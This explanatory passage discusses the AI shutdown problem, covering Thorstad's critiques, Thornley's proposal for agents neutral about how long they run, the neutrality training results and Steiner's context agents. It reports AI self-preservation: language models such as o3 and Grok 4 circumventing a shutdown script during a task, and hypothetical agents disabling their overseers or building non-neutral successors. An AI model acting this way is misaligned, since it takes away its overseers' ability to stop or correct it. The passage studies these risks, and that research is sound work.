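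A request to shut down can itself change what an agent prefers. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Suppose a maximiser expects 10 from staying on and 0 from shutting down. If someone asks it to stop, it may infer that there is a 2 per cent chance that carrying on will cause a disaster worth −1,000. Staying on is then worth

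0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2,

so the maximiser shuts down. This works only if the agent cares about such disasters and takes the request as evidence of one. Thorstad argues that people who expect catastrophic resistance to shutdown are assuming that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and that they need to defend this assumption.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a reason to think trained agents may avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent has learned a reward function that fits its training, and it can shut down in a situation it has never met. If the function favours shutting down, we can swap the rewards of shutdown and of a state the agent can revisit, and the new function will fit the training equally well. With the new function, an agent that gives enough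 weight to later rewards stays on to collect the higher reward repeatedly.

Thorstad objects to treating these reward functions as equally likely results of training. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it is unfamiliar. AI systems also learn general features of situations, though not perfectly. His objection to the assumption of equal likelihood seems right, but it doesn't show that a particular system has learned the right lesson about shutdown.

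### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Elliott Thornley, who proposed the rule against choosing options worse than ones already rejected, wants to use gaps in preferences to make agents safer. In 2024, he proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the reverse preference will try to cause it.

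*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent still prefers doing a job well to doing it badly in the same amount of time, but it has no preference between a long trajectory and a short one. Under some further conditions, it maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

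Suppose a robot collects coins until it shuts down, after either a short run or a long one. It can give up one coin to block the shutdown button.

| | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 9 | 50% | 6 |
| Block the button | 2 | 8 | 90% | 7.4 |

A maximiser blocks the button because 7.4 is more than 6. Thornley's agent compares runs of the same length. Blocking the button would leave it with one coin fewer whether the run is short or long, so it doesn't block it. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up a coin to be shut down sooner.

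An agent with a gap in its preferences may still resist shutdown, depending on which options the gap lies between. A person with no preference between law and music might still give something up to stay alive for either career. Thornley's agent has no preference between shutting down later and shutting down sooner, so it has no reason to give anything up for more time.

### Training agents to be neutral

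In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids where they could influence how long a run lasted. The reward for coins shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length over a series of runs, so the agent learns to vary the length while collecting as many coins as it can in each run.

They measured two qualities. *Neutrality* is

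−Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where the number available depends on the length of the run. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

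Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and to language models. In a post of the same name about the work, they report that their reinforcement learning agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents with a more conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. They also gave the language models a kind of choice that was not in their training, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred.

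| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly carried over to the new choice, but a 0.30 probability of paying is still high for a safety measure. A model that had five independent opportunities to pay, and took each with that probability, would pay at least once about 83 per cent of the time.

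Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not reflect a loss in performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always chooses the long run gets 100. Both have perfect usefulness scores, because each collects every coin available in the time it has. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues know their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

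Thornley compares neutral agents to someone who argues against paying taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will have more money if they don't pay. The mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely. His agent reasons in the same way about the shutdown button, but here its designer wants it to ignore its influence on whether the button is pressed.

The performance lost this way depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If people do, they can leave a neutral agent running for as long as they find it useful. The loss is more serious if the agent has to keep itself running, for example by recharging its battery when a flat battery counts as shutdown.

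It is also unclear whether the gap would last, since the agent has no particular reason to protect it. A neutral agent might build another agent that isn't neutral. It wouldn't give anything up to hide this, so people should notice more easily, but they would still have to be watching.

### Whether learned contexts prevent extreme plans

Steiner hopes that the structure of an agent's plans can prevent extreme behaviour even if its goal is vague. In *Hierarchical planning*, he considers an agent told to "do good things". A powerful maximiser might find the easiest plan that technically counts as good, and kill anyone who could stop it. In a context agent, "do good things" could lead to a context for choosing a cause, and then to one for fighting malaria. The agent would then work on malaria, because the contexts it learned from people contain ordinary projects.

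He compares this to a *quantiliser*, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring part of some starting distribution of options. Its behaviour depends heavily on that distribution. If the robot with four outcomes starts with all of them equally likely and picks from the top half, it behaves exactly like the satisficer that chooses at random, staying on three quarters of the time.

Now suppose the robot's starting distribution comes from people who switched it off 97 per cent of the time and sent it to each of the three rooms 1 per cent of the time. The rooms make up at most 3 of the 50 percentage points in the top half of this distribution, and switching off makes up the rest. Averaged over the 24 orders, the robot stays on only 3 per cent of the time. The robot selects from the top half in both cases, so the improvement comes from what people usually do.

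A context agent is protected in a similar way. If its malaria context contains only ordinary health projects, the agent won't find a plan to disable its overseers there, however hard it searches. But it will also miss good plans that nobody has thought of. Steiner accepts that an AI could probably do better by some measure than a plan people understand, but he would rather treat the restriction as a legitimate part of human values than as a sacrifice made for safety.

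The earlier objection about creativity applies to this hope. Steiner suggests that the agent might choose to "design a new solution" or combine existing contexts, although he isn't sure it could learn to combine them by imitating people. A context for designing solutions would need to contain plans that people haven't considered. If the agent searched a million of them and the ten with the highest scores involved disabling its overseers, it would choose one of the ten. The agent's safety depends more on its reward function as the search widens, which is the problem contexts were meant to solve.

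### Agents with written goals

Many current AI agents resemble BDI agents on the surface. Someone gives a language model an objective in ordinary words, the model writes a plan, and software carries it out and reports the results back. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that such *language agents* are easier to align reliably than reinforcement learning agents, and therefore less risky. Their goals, beliefs and plans are in plain language, so people can state what they want and read what the agent intends to do.

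Readable plans make some problems easier to notice. But a plan can be harmless at the level people read and harmful in its details, just as "leave the room" didn't reveal which door the robot would use. The model that fills in the details may also have learned tendencies that nobody wrote down, and its written reasons may not determine its actions.

Experiments show that a plainly stated goal doesn't guarantee an agent will accept shutdown. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen language models to solve mathematics problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found ways to continue between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for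 Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The models may simply have been trying to finish their task. The resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to request problems. This is reassuring about the models' motives, but an agent's design could still lead it to resist shutdown. A BDI agent that sticks to its intentions could ignore a shutdown request because it conflicts with its current plan, without valuing survival or calculating what it would gain by staying on. A filter override for shutdown requests would address this if the agent recognised the request. Researchers could check this across many kinds of work with a method like that of *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns existing agent trajectories into shutdown tests.
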